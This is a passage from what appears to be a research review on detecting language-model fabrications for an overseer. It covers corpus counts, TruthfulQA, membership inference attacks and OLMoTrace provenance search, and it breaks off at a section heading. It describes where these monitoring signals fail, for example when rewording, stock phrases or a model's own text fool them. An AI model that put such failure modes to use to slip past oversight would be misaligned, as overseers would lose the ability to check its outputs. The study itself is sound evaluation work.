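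However, some of these names are not really errors. One is "rest_framework", a working module that programmers install under a different name, so a search of the official package index doesn't find it. Its familiarity was better evidence than the label. Others, such as "your_project_directory", are placeholders that a programmer would know to replace.

The senator example shows why Type A errors are harder to interpret. Even if the correct college is in the corpus, the model's wrong answer may or may not look new. The questions covered twelve popular colleges, and a well-known senator probably appears in the same document as most of them, such as in a speech or a list of alumni. A co-occurrence check would then miss the false claim, although a search for the exact statement might flag it.

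Training-data counts are mostly unhelpful for checking summaries. If an article reports on an event from this week, both a faithful sentence and a mistaken one may be new to the corpus, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare them with the article.

The historical meetings are the most favorable case for a novelty flag. One prompt asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A co-occurrence search would probably find little or nothing to support such a meeting. But a correct reply that the two never met would have the same low count, because both names come from the question.

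These tasks are too different to average into one overall share, and most of the samples are small. Still, the results show that the share of errors that would look familiar depends strongly on the kind of task, and is large for some tasks.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Training data can make false answers likely. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in the text a model trains on. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

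The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave an unhelpful description of mirrors. One explanation is that larger models learn their training text better, including its superstitions.

The scores are now only of historical interest, and they overstate how often models made such mistakes, because Lin and colleagues removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But a corpus search for "seven years of bad luck" would still find many matches, so novelty detection would rate this false answer as safer than an accurate statement in unusual words.

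### Errors about facts that a model has stored

Newer models have probably learned most of the facts that such question sets ask about. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to just before the answer and asking it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

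By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they could not recall 25% to 33% of them when asked in other ways. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Most of these models' errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge, which weakens the argument that a low count reveals what a model never learned. The best models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of the rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A count could therefore help predict which facts a model will have trouble recalling, even if it has stored them. Since all the facts came from Wikipedia, the test provides little evidence about the private or obscure details for which Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts fabrication.

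### Comparing meaning with a trusted collection

All the counts so far depend on exact words. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, compare meanings instead, but with a collection the user trusts rather than the model's training data. They turn each sentence into an embedding and record how the embedding changes from one sentence to the next. For a new pair of sentences, the score is

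ζ = average of |Dᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ

where D is the change between the two sentences, μ is the average change that follows similar sentences in the collection, and σ is how much those changes vary. The average covers the 50 components of the embedding with the largest differences. A high ζ means that the second sentence is an unusual continuation of the first.

In a controlled test on US federal regulations, the score had an AUROC of 0.98 at distinguishing faithful rewordings from versions that a language model had altered. The altered versions could be easy to spot; one said that an intermediary could charge a fee under "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". Comparing each change with only the nearest example in the collection worked just as well as the more elaborate averaging.

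A more realistic test gave weaker results. GPT-OSS-20B answered questions about the 2016 regulations without seeing the text, and a larger model graded the answers. The average ζ was 1.23 for supported answers and 1.58 for contradicted ones. Kersting and colleagues excluded partly supported answers, which left 115 supported answers and 714 that were unsupported or contradicted. Their method gave no verdict on half of the cases. In the other half, 92% of its flags were correct, and it caught 78% of the errors.

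These figures are weaker than they look because 86% of the answers were wrong. Flagging every answer would have been right 86% of the time and caught every error. An ordinary search for similar sentence pairs also did slightly better than ζ on the combined measure. The test therefore gives little evidence that measuring novelty in meaning is enough to find errors in real answers.

### Why other studies favor corpus statistics

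Min and colleagues argue that corpus statistics are a better guide than a model's confidence, but Zhang and colleagues found that log-probability did better than every count. Both can be right because the studies measured different things.

The most important difference between these studies is what they count. Zhang and colleagues counted phrases, including many with no factual content, such as "what is classified using the". QuCo-RAG counts passages that contain both entities in a claim, which is closer to testing whether the corpus supports the claim. The audit by Fan and colleagues suggests that such counts help predict whether a sentence is correct. Even counts of a single entity depend on which mentions the researcher includes. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of an entity under any name separately from mentions under the particular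 name in the question. It also leaves out names with no recorded mentions, so, like the work of Kandpal and colleagues, it can't show what a count of zero indicates about whether an answer is true.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a score could separate right answers from wrong ones, while Min and colleagues measured the accuracy of a whole system, which depends on more than detection.

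RedPajama-INCITE is much weaker than OLMo-2 or GPT-5, and some of its failures, such as replying "Q:", would be rare in a current model. Min and colleagues also used questions that combine several facts about named entities, which suit a co-occurrence check. Together, the results suggest that phrase counts are a poor detector and that entity-pair counts may be useful for claims about names. Neither study compared entity-pair counts with log-probability as detectors on the same answers.

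### How many flags would be correct

Whether entity-pair counts are good enough for an overseer depends largely on the false alarm rate, which Min and colleagues did not measure. Suppose, for example, that a model writes 1,000 sentences, 100 of them false, and a detector catches half of the false ones, about the share that QuCo-RAG's co-occurrence check caught.

| False alarm rate | False sentences flagged | True sentences flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Approximate AUROC |
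|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 50 | 270 | 16% | 0.64 |

The last column assumes that the scores of true and false sentences form two bell curves of equal width. Real counts are less regular, so the column is only a rough guide to what each row requires. With an AUROC of 0.6, like that of the question counts, catching half of the errors would also flag about 36% of the true sentences, which is worse than the bottom row.

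A detector in the top row could justify a warning to the reader. In the middle row, a flag might justify an automatic lookup, but a person who checked every flagged sentence would find about two-thirds of them correct. In the bottom row, flagged sentences are false only somewhat more often than the 10% expected from random selection. All three detectors miss 50 false sentences, so between 5% and 7% of unflagged sentences are false.

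### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would test phrase counts, entity-pair counts, log-probability, and agreement between repeated answers on the same claims from a capable, fully open model. Researchers would collect several thousand claims from the model's ordinary answers, including true claims and claims with a count of zero. Human checkers would judge each claim without seeing its scores.

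The main result should be each signal's false alarm rate when it catches half of the errors, reported separately for names and dates, derived claims, and summaries of a supplied text. A test set with 1,000 true claims would measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. Another important test would be whether adding counts to log-probability still helps on new questions.

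Much of what researchers need to get these counts already exists. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), anyone can query the main pretraining corpus of OLMo-2 in about 30 milliseconds, so 100,000 searches would take less than an hour. An index that is down also returns nothing, according to the same paper, so researchers would have to confirm that the index was working whenever a search found no matches. The index also omits text from the last stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, so they would need to add that text and the data from later training.

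A smaller experiment could test cause and effect. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with about 400 million entity mentions already marked, which is small enough to train on repeatedly. Researchers could remove every passage that links two entities, retrain the model, and see whether it then produces a false link or infers the correct one from other passages.

The larger experiment should also include a search of a trusted reference such as Wikipedia. If entity-pair counts in the training corpus caught errors that both log-probability and the reference search missed, at the same false alarm rate, novelty relative to training data would be a useful additional check. If the reference search did as well or better, an overseer would have little reason to use the training corpus to find factual errors in model outputs.

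## Whether membership inference can replace access to the training data

All the counts in the previous section require searching a corpus, and the developers of most leading models keep their training data secret. An overseer can search an open corpus instead, but that corpus may lack the rare documents that matter most. Membership inference seems to avoid this problem, because it uses only the model's behavior to judge whether the model trained on a given text. An overseer could score each answer this way and treat a low score as a sign of novelty.

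Membership inference can replace access to the training data only if its scores separate training text from unseen text, even when the model itself wrote the text. The evidence on both points is discouraging.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test compares two explanations for the same observation. Here the observation is a finished model M, and the question is whether a text x was in its training data. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write the two hypotheses as:

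H₀: M is the result of training on a random dataset D′

H₁: M is the result of training on D′ plus x

A membership inference method computes a score from M's behavior on x and chooses H₁ if the score is above a threshold. Researchers call texts from the training data "members" and all other texts "non-members". They often call the method an "attack" because much of this work is about privacy.

Most methods start with the probabilities that M gives to the tokens in x. The table applies five common scores to an invented example, "The tower opened in 1962". Each word is one token, and the log-probabilities are −0.9, −3.0, −1.6, −0.3 and −0.2. L_M(x) is their average. For all five scores, a higher value suggests membership.

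| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L_M(x) | −6.0 ÷ 5 = −1.2 |
| Reference model | L_M(x) − L_R(x) | −1.2 − (−1.5) = 0.3 |
| Perturbed neighbors | L_M(x) − average of L_M(x̃) | −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8 |
| Min-K% | average log-probability of the k% least likely tokens | −3.0 |
| Min-K%++ | average of (log-probability − μ) ÷ σ over those tokens | (−3.0 − (−3.6)) ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 |

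A model's loss on a text is its average log-probability with the sign reversed. Used alone, it mostly reflects how predictable the text is, so a stock phrase looks like training text wherever it comes from. The other scores try to correct for this:

- The reference score subtracts the result from a second model, R, that ideally did not train on x. In the example, R gives the sentence an average of −1.5.
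- The neighbor score compares x with slightly altered copies, x̃, such as "The tower closed in 1962". The copies average −2.0 here.
- Min-K% looks only at the most surprising tokens, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few of them. If k is 20, that means one token in five, which is "tower".
- Min-K%++ also considers how uncertain the model was at that point. μ is the log-probability that the model would expect on average from its own predictions, and σ is the standard deviation. Many words can follow "The", so μ is low and "tower" turns out to be less surprising than average.

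Another common score, zlib, divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with a standard program. This adjusts for repetitive text, which is easy to predict but also compresses well.

### Early results and how they went wrong

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested all of these scores except Min-K%++ on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUROC above 0.6. On a sample of the whole Pile, the AUROCs for the largest model ranged from 0.51 to 0.56.

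Part of the reason is that the models saw most documents only about once, among hundreds of billions of tokens. The non-members also overlapped with the training data. On average, 33% of the 7-grams in the unseen Wikipedia articles occurred in it, as did 41% of those in unseen biomedical papers. Choosing a reference model was hard too, because its training data should be similar to the target model's but overlap little with it, and developers all collect text from the same web.

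Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in texts that the models had trained on. Membership inference methods then classed the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. A model's light rewording of its training data could therefore be rated as more novel than text that is actually new.

Other researchers had reported AUROCs of around 0.8. Many of their tests used older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that simple "blind" classifiers, which never query the model, could reliably separate the two groups, and concluded that such evaluations can't be trusted. For example, a text that mentions an event from 2023 can't have been in a corpus collected in 2022. LOS-Net's high scores on book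 excerpts are therefore hard to interpret unless someone also runs a blind classifier on the same texts.

### A stronger attack

The poor results might have come from weak methods. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest available. LiRA requires many reference models trained in the same way as the target, some with x in their data and some without. It fits one distribution to the losses on x of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not. The membership score is the likelihood of the target's loss under the first distribution divided by its likelihood under the second.

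Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters. When each model made one pass through an amount of data suited to its size, which is close to normal practice, the AUROC for membership inference never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data made training examples easier to detect, and the AUROC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

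Methods that need less compute probably can't improve much on these figures for similar models. An outside overseer can't train even a few copies of a leading proprietary model, let alone the 128 that most of these experiments used.

Verdicts on individual texts were even less reliable than the averages suggest. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model on the same 500,000 texts and changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the training data. The attack's AUROC was stable across the copies, at about 0.75. But with a threshold that misclassified 2% of the non-members, the verdicts on 18% of the members varied across the copies in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

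Even when membership inference correctly identifies a text as training data, the model may not be able to recall it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for another model, 713 were in its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of each text, the model's highest probability of producing the next 50 exactly was 0.0067, and for most texts it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less. These were small models trained for a single pass over the data, and larger models memorize more. Still, membership inference can detect a text whose contents the model has not retained, so a high score is weak evidence that the model learned the facts in it.

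### OLMo-Detect

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes most of the flaws in earlier tests. The benchmark is built from the open training data of OLMo 2 and covers nine types of text from pretraining, mid-training (a later stage with selected high-quality data) and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

They matched members and non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in quality and date. They also used infini-gram to discard any non-member that shared at least 20% of its 13-grams with the training data. The remaining non-members shared about 5% on average. As a final check, they trained a blind classifier on the words alone, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text.

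Shi and colleagues then tested 18 methods, 15 of which need no labeled examples. The table shows AUROCs for some of those 15, averaged over four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Perturbed neighbors | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
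| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best. Min-K%++ did much worse than the simpler Min-K%, perhaps because its correction removes part of the signal. The best method trained on labeled examples also reached 0.68 but fell to 0.61 on types of text not in those examples.

The high figures for mid-training come mainly from mathematics. On three sets of specially written problems and solutions, the more effective methods averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. Membership inference may therefore be useful for checking whether a model trained on a particular mathematics benchmark.

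Membership inference is less useful to an overseer who wants to check facts, because models learn most facts from pretraining text such as web pages and academic papers. None of the 15 methods had an average AUROC above 0.61 on this text, and the more effective ones averaged 0.50 on academic papers. If the scores for training texts and unseen texts form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.59 means a detector set to flag 5% of training texts would flag only about 9% of unseen ones.

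Even these results probably overstate how well an overseer would do, because of two features of the benchmark. Its passages averaged about 200 to 1,900 tokens, depending on the type of text, while a single claim might have 20. Hayes and colleagues found that the members easiest to detect tended to be longer. The benchmark's careful matching is also impossible in practice. When Shi and colleagues picked members at random instead, AUROCs rose or fell by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, AUROC rose by 0.29 for loss and fell by 0.31 for zlib. A threshold that works on one mix of texts may therefore fail on another.

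### Models that return only text

All the scores above need token probabilities, which the developers of proprietary models often withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a method that needs only the model's written output. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) used this method as a baseline for attacks designed by AI agents. The agents proposed, coded and tested up to 100 ideas for each combination of model and dataset.

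On two older open models and three types of text, the baseline had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69, and the agents' attacks had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75. This is a clear improvement, and better agents may find stronger attacks. But the agents developed each attack using examples already labeled as members or non-members of the target model's training data, and the most effective approach differed between datasets. An overseer of a model with a secret corpus would have few reliable labels.

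### What a model encodes but does not express

A low membership score can also mean that a model's output probabilities fail to reveal what it learned. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measure how much information about a text is present in a model's activations and how much of it the model uses. At each layer, they compare two ways of predicting the text's next token:

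- D, the decodable information, is how much better a simple classifier predicts the token from the activations than from general token frequencies.
- U, the used information, is the same improvement when the model's own output layer reads the activations.

The gap, D − U, is information that the layer encodes but the model's output layer can't yet read. Dai and colleagues isolate the effect of membership by measuring how further training changes D and U for members and subtracting the change for non-members.

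Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example texts, raised both U and D more for members. A reinforcement learning method designed to expose membership instead lowered U for all texts, but less for members, which left them with an advantage of 0.18 to 0.20 in log-probability per token at the final layer. D showed no comparable difference. The method seems to have changed how the model used information about members without adding much to it. This suggests that ordinary output probabilities can understate what a model encodes. But the method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with a proprietary one.

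Probes that read membership directly from a model's activations are not yet reliable either. They reached an AUROC of 0.78, well above a blind classifier, on a test that separates members from non-members by date. But they reached only 0.55 and 0.61 on two sets of post-training data in which members and non-members came from the same source.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues included 64 mathematics problems among the 640 used to train a model through reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and did not include the written solutions. The model's loss on those solutions distinguished the problems used in training from other problems no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 both before and after the training. Two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions raised the AUROC to 0.91.

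The practice did affect the model's behavior. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the practiced problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on similar unpracticed ones. The final gap between the two accuracies has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But developers commonly use this kind of training to improve models' performance in mathematics and coding, and membership scores based on loss could miss it entirely.

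### One test for membership and machine authorship

The tests so far compared training texts with similar texts from the same sources, but an overseer would score text that the model had just written. A model usually writes tokens that it gives a high probability, and most membership scores treat high probability as a sign that a text was in the training data. The model's output could therefore score as training data even when it is new.

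Koike and colleagues proved a theorem about this connection. Detecting machine authorship means deciding whether a text came from a model M or from human writing, which they represent as a distribution Q. They show that under certain assumptions, the best possible score for both authorship and membership is

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

where P_M(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text and P_Q(x) is its probability in human writing. "Best" means that no other score detects more true cases at the same rate of false positives.

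For authorship, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two known distributions. For membership, the proof has three steps:

1. Assume that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training set perfectly. If x makes up k of the N training texts, then P_M(x) = k/N.
2. If x got into the training set only by chance, the expected number of copies is N × P_Q(x). If someone deliberately included x, there is one guaranteed copy plus any that got in by chance.
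3. Dividing the probability of k copies under deliberate inclusion by the probability under chance gives k / (N × P_Q(x)). Since k/N is P_M(x), this is the same ratio as for authorship.

For example, suppose a training set has one million texts, and x has a probability of one in ten million in human writing. Chance alone would produce 0.1 copies on average, so a single copy gives a ratio of 10.

The assumption of a perfect fit is unrealistic, and it rules out fabrication, which is what an overseer cares about. A perfectly fitted model assigns each text a probability equal to its share of the training set and assigns zero to everything else, so it can write only complete training texts. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that real models usually make only one pass through their data, and that other scores may then be better for membership. The theorem shows why the two tasks are related, but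 it doesn't prove that a real model's fabrications will look like training text.

Their experiments suggest that the relationship also holds for real models. They ranked 15 methods by how well each detected membership in the Pythia models' training data, and by how well each detected text from three other models. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order, and 0.78 among the ten methods best at detecting membership. Binoculars, which other researchers had designed to detect machine text, ranked first on both tasks. It compares a text's log-probability with the value expected from a second model's predictions.

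This correlation is between rankings of methods. It doesn't show whether a particular machine-written text will score as highly as a particular training text.

### When a model's own text looks like training data

To test this directly, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, gave a language model the first 30 tokens of each of a set of human-written non-members and had it write continuations of up to 200 tokens. They used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to compare these continuations with text from its own training data. The table shows AUROCs for Wikipedia articles. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the non-members looked more like training text than the real training text did.

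| Source of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

About 98% of the time, Min-K%++ gave a higher score to a passage GPT-Neo had written than to one the model had trained on. An overseer using this score to detect novelty would flag real training text as novel long before most of the model's own writing.

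*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. As a model began to memorize its training images, the membership scores of its generated images rose along with those of the training images, while the scores of unseen test images stayed about the same.

Zlib was the only score with an AUROC above 0.5 for every source, but it was probably responding to something other than membership. On academic papers, its AUROC was 0.996 when the non-members were written by Llama 2 and 0.784 when they were written by humans. Koike and colleagues found that machine text is easier to compress than human text. Zlib divides a text's loss by its compressed size, so at the same loss, text that compresses more looks less like training data, which may explain the result. If so, zlib might also make a memorized passage in a model's answer look new. In Koike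 and colleagues' tests, however, the lower loss of machine text roughly canceled this effect, so the direction of the error may depend on the text.

Naseh and Mireshghallah did not sort the generated passages into true and false or check which phrases came from the training data. A membership score might still rank a model's memorized sentences above its fabrications, which is the comparison that matters to an overseer, even if it ranks both above human writing.

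### How a fabrication and a memorized sentence can score the same

The table gives invented log-probabilities for two sentences that a model might write. The model has memorized the sentence about the Space Needle, and the sentence about Xawery Żuławski's mother is false. Each word again counts as one token.

| Memorized sentence | Log-probability | Fabricated sentence | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
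| The | −0.5 | His | −0.5 |
| Space | −0.9 | mother | −0.1 |
| Needle | −0.1 | is | −0.2 |
| opened | −1.2 | named | −0.9 |
| in | −0.2 | Anna | −1.2 |
| 1962 | −0.1 | Żuławski | −0.1 |

Both sentences average −0.5, so they have the same loss. They also have the same Min-K% score for any k, because their tokens have the same six log-probabilities in a different order. If a reference model gave both an average of −0.9, each would have a reference score of 0.4.

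The fabricated sentence scores well because most of it is easy to predict. The question already identifies the subject as someone's mother, her surname is the same as her son's, and Anna is a common Polish name. In the memorized sentence, the least likely word is "opened", but only because the model could have written "was built" instead.

An overseer could learn more by looking at which words the model is uncertain about, since the claim depends on the word "Anna". But that would measure the model's confidence in a fact, which doesn't require membership inference.

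### What might avoid the problem

One option is to compare a large model's scores with a small model's. *AttenMIA* (2026) notes that memorized text is disproportionately easy for large models relative to small ones. A small model might fail to predict when the Space Needle opened but could still predict that a Polish woman is named Anna. If it gave the memorized sentence an average of −1.5 and the fabricated one −0.7, the reference scores would be 1.0 and 0.2, and the overseer could tell the sentences apart.

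Membership inference is difficult on model outputs because a large model also tends to assign high probability to its own phrasing, whether or not it memorized the content. The reference score of 0.06 for GPT-Neo's own Wikipedia text suggests that this effect can be very strong. The score on academic papers was 0.43, which is less extreme but still worse than guessing.

Scoring the answer with a different model avoids some of this bias. When GPT-Neo scored text by four other models, the reference score was above 0.5 in seven of eight comparisons. But Loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++ still rated Wikipedia text written by each of the four models as more like training data than real Wikipedia text was. A different model also has different training data, so its score doesn't directly show what the original model learned. If the scoring model is fully open, an overseer can search its corpus instead of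 relying on the score.

The overseer could also keep the wording fixed and change only the fact, comparing the probability of "1962" with that of other years and the probability of "Anna" with that of other first names. Suppose that "1962" has a log-probability of −0.1 and the next most likely year has −6.0, while "Anna" has −1.2 and "Maria" has −1.5. The differences are 5.9 and 0.3, so the model assigns "1962" a much higher probability than any other year, but "Anna" only a slightly higher one than "Maria".

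This cancels out most of the effect of fluent wording and may well be useful. But the remaining signal is again the model's confidence in the fact, which Cheang et al. and Simhi et al. found can be high even when the model is wrong.

### A test on the model's own sentences

Researchers would have to compare sentences from the same model to show that membership scores add anything. The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section could supply these sentences, since it would collect human-checked claims from a fully open model. Researchers would then search the model's training data to separate sentences that repeat or restate training text from false sentences that have no counterpart in it.

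*AttenMIA* already includes a related test. It ranks a model's continuations of given texts by membership score and measures how closely the ranking agrees with their similarity to the original continuations. This works well for finding memorized passages, but a continuation can differ from the original and still be true, so the test doesn't show whether a low score indicates a fabrication.

To test whether membership inference can detect fabrications, researchers should match memorized and fabricated sentences in length, subject and average log-probability, and confirm that a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, can't tell them apart. They should also compare each membership score with the log-probability of the name or date the claim depends on. If the membership scores had AUROCs near 0.5 on the matched sentences, the scores would only measure how predictable the sentences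 are, which an overseer could learn from log-probability alone.

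## How common phrases and rewording distort the measurement

A corpus search avoids the main problem with membership scores, because its counts do not depend on the probability a model assigns to its own sentences. But the counts depend heavily on wording, which causes two opposite errors. Stock phrases can make an invented claim look as if it has precedents (false familiarity), and unusual wording can make a well-known fact look new (false novelty).

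### Sentences with misleading scores

Suppose a novelty score is the share of a sentence's 4-grams that never occur in the corpus, with each word as one token. A model writes that "Anna Żuławski is widely regarded as one of the most important writers of the twentieth century", although no such writer exists. The sentence has 13 4-grams, and only the first two include any part of her name. If the corpus contains the other 11, the novelty score is 2/13, or 15%. If the model added "and her books remain popular to this day", and the corpus contained the eight added 4-grams too, the score would fall to 10%.

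The model also writes that "Seattle raised its famous needle to greet fairgoers in 1962". The sentence is true but oddly worded. If only one of the sentence's seven 4-grams appears in the corpus, its score is 6/7, or 86%. Any threshold between 15% and 86% would flag this true sentence and pass the false one.

The earlier example of a wrong date, "the Space Needle was built for the 1964 World Fair", could even score zero. New York held a world's fair that year, so the corpus probably contains "built for the 1964".

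### How OLMoTrace selects matches

Liu and colleagues designed OLMoTrace to show users where a model may have learned its wording, so they needed a way to hide trivial matches. The system works in five steps:

1. Matching. It finds all maximal matching spans. These are runs of tokens that occur in the training data and are not part of a longer run that also does. A span cannot start or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a period or line break.
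2. Filtering. It keeps the spans with the lowest span unigram probability, a measure that favors long spans and uncommon words. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so a response of 458 tokens would have 23.
3. Retrieval. It fetches up to 10 passages that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merging. It joins overlapping spans, and passages that come from the same document.
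5. Ranking. It sorts the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's response.

The span unigram probability is

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of all tokens in the training data that are t. For example, suppose that "was" makes up 0.5% of the corpus, "one" 0.2%, "of" 2% and "the" 5%. The span "was one of the" then has a probability of 0.005 × 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 10⁻⁸. If "Małgorzata" has a share of 10⁻⁷ and "Braunek" 10⁻⁸, the span "Małgorzata Braunek" has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. OLMoTrace would prefer the name, even though it is half as long.

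However, the formula treats words as independent, so it underestimates how common a long cliché is. The stock phrase from "is widely" to "century" in the sentence about Anna Żuławski has 14 words. Even if each word made up 1% of the corpus, the phrase would score 10⁻²⁸ and look far more distinctive than Braunek's name. Using probabilities for pairs or triples of words would reduce this problem, but Liu and colleagues found them harder to store.

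In a test of the system on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. At least 2 was the score for 63% of the top documents and 55% of the top five. In an earlier version, switching from span length to span unigram probability raised the share of relevant top documents from 57% to 64%. The benefit is uncertain because the difference is only seven conversations.

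These ratings measure whether a document is about the right subject, not whether it supports the answer. An article that correctly dates the Space Needle to 1962 would still be rated highly relevant to an answer that gives 1964. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the model's output or as evidence for it.

### Familiar text in ordinary answers

Fairly long matches are common even when nobody is trying to make a model repeat its training data. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2024) gave everyday writing tasks to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the models' answers. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. For stories, explanations and film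 reviews written by people, the median share was zero.

Some matches were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of pages. Others were clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". A minimum length of 50 characters therefore does not separate memorized text from stock phrases.

The overlap carries some information about training. When the models wrote news articles about events before their knowledge cutoff, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. But it also depends on the type of text. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. A detector with a single threshold would tend to pass encyclopedia articles and flag stories, whether or not they were accurate.

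Instructions about style also affect the measurement. When Aerni and colleagues told the Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap fell from about 16% to 6%. An overseer would see more novelty even though the models' knowledge had not changed.

An answer can contain a distinctive match to the training data and still be wrong. The models often reproduced real statements from news interviews word for word, but sometimes credited them to the wrong source. The longest match in such an answer is the genuine quotation, which does not include the incorrect attribution.

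### How renaming variables breaks a match

Code is a good test of false novelty because renaming a variable can make code look new without changing what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from an open collection of code. To imitate a model that adapts its training data, they gave each word of more than three characters that occurred more than twice a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string. They tested how well three methods could find a fragment's source among 100,000 pieces of code.

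The first method was OLMoTrace. The second was Winnowing, an older plagiarism detector that converts short runs of characters in two texts into numerical fingerprints and compares them. The third was a hybrid that uses embeddings to find 100 candidates and then ranks them with Winnowing. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage. A search scores 100 if the true source ranks first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

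| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did best on the shortest fragments, which usually stay intact because they contain only about two identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on). A 60-token fragment contains about 16, and each one that is renamed splits a long match into shorter ones that many other programs share. Winnowing loses only the fingerprints around the new name, so the rest still count toward the true source.

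Gurioli and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on adapted fragments but apparently adapted only half of the fragments for the other two methods, so the comparison probably favors those methods somewhat. This can't explain a gap of 45 points at 60 tokens, though, because raising the chance of replacement from 10% to 60% lowered the hybrid's average score by only four points. They don't report how OLMoTrace performed on unaltered fragments, so it's unclear exactly how much renaming lowered its score.

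### Learning from near-copies

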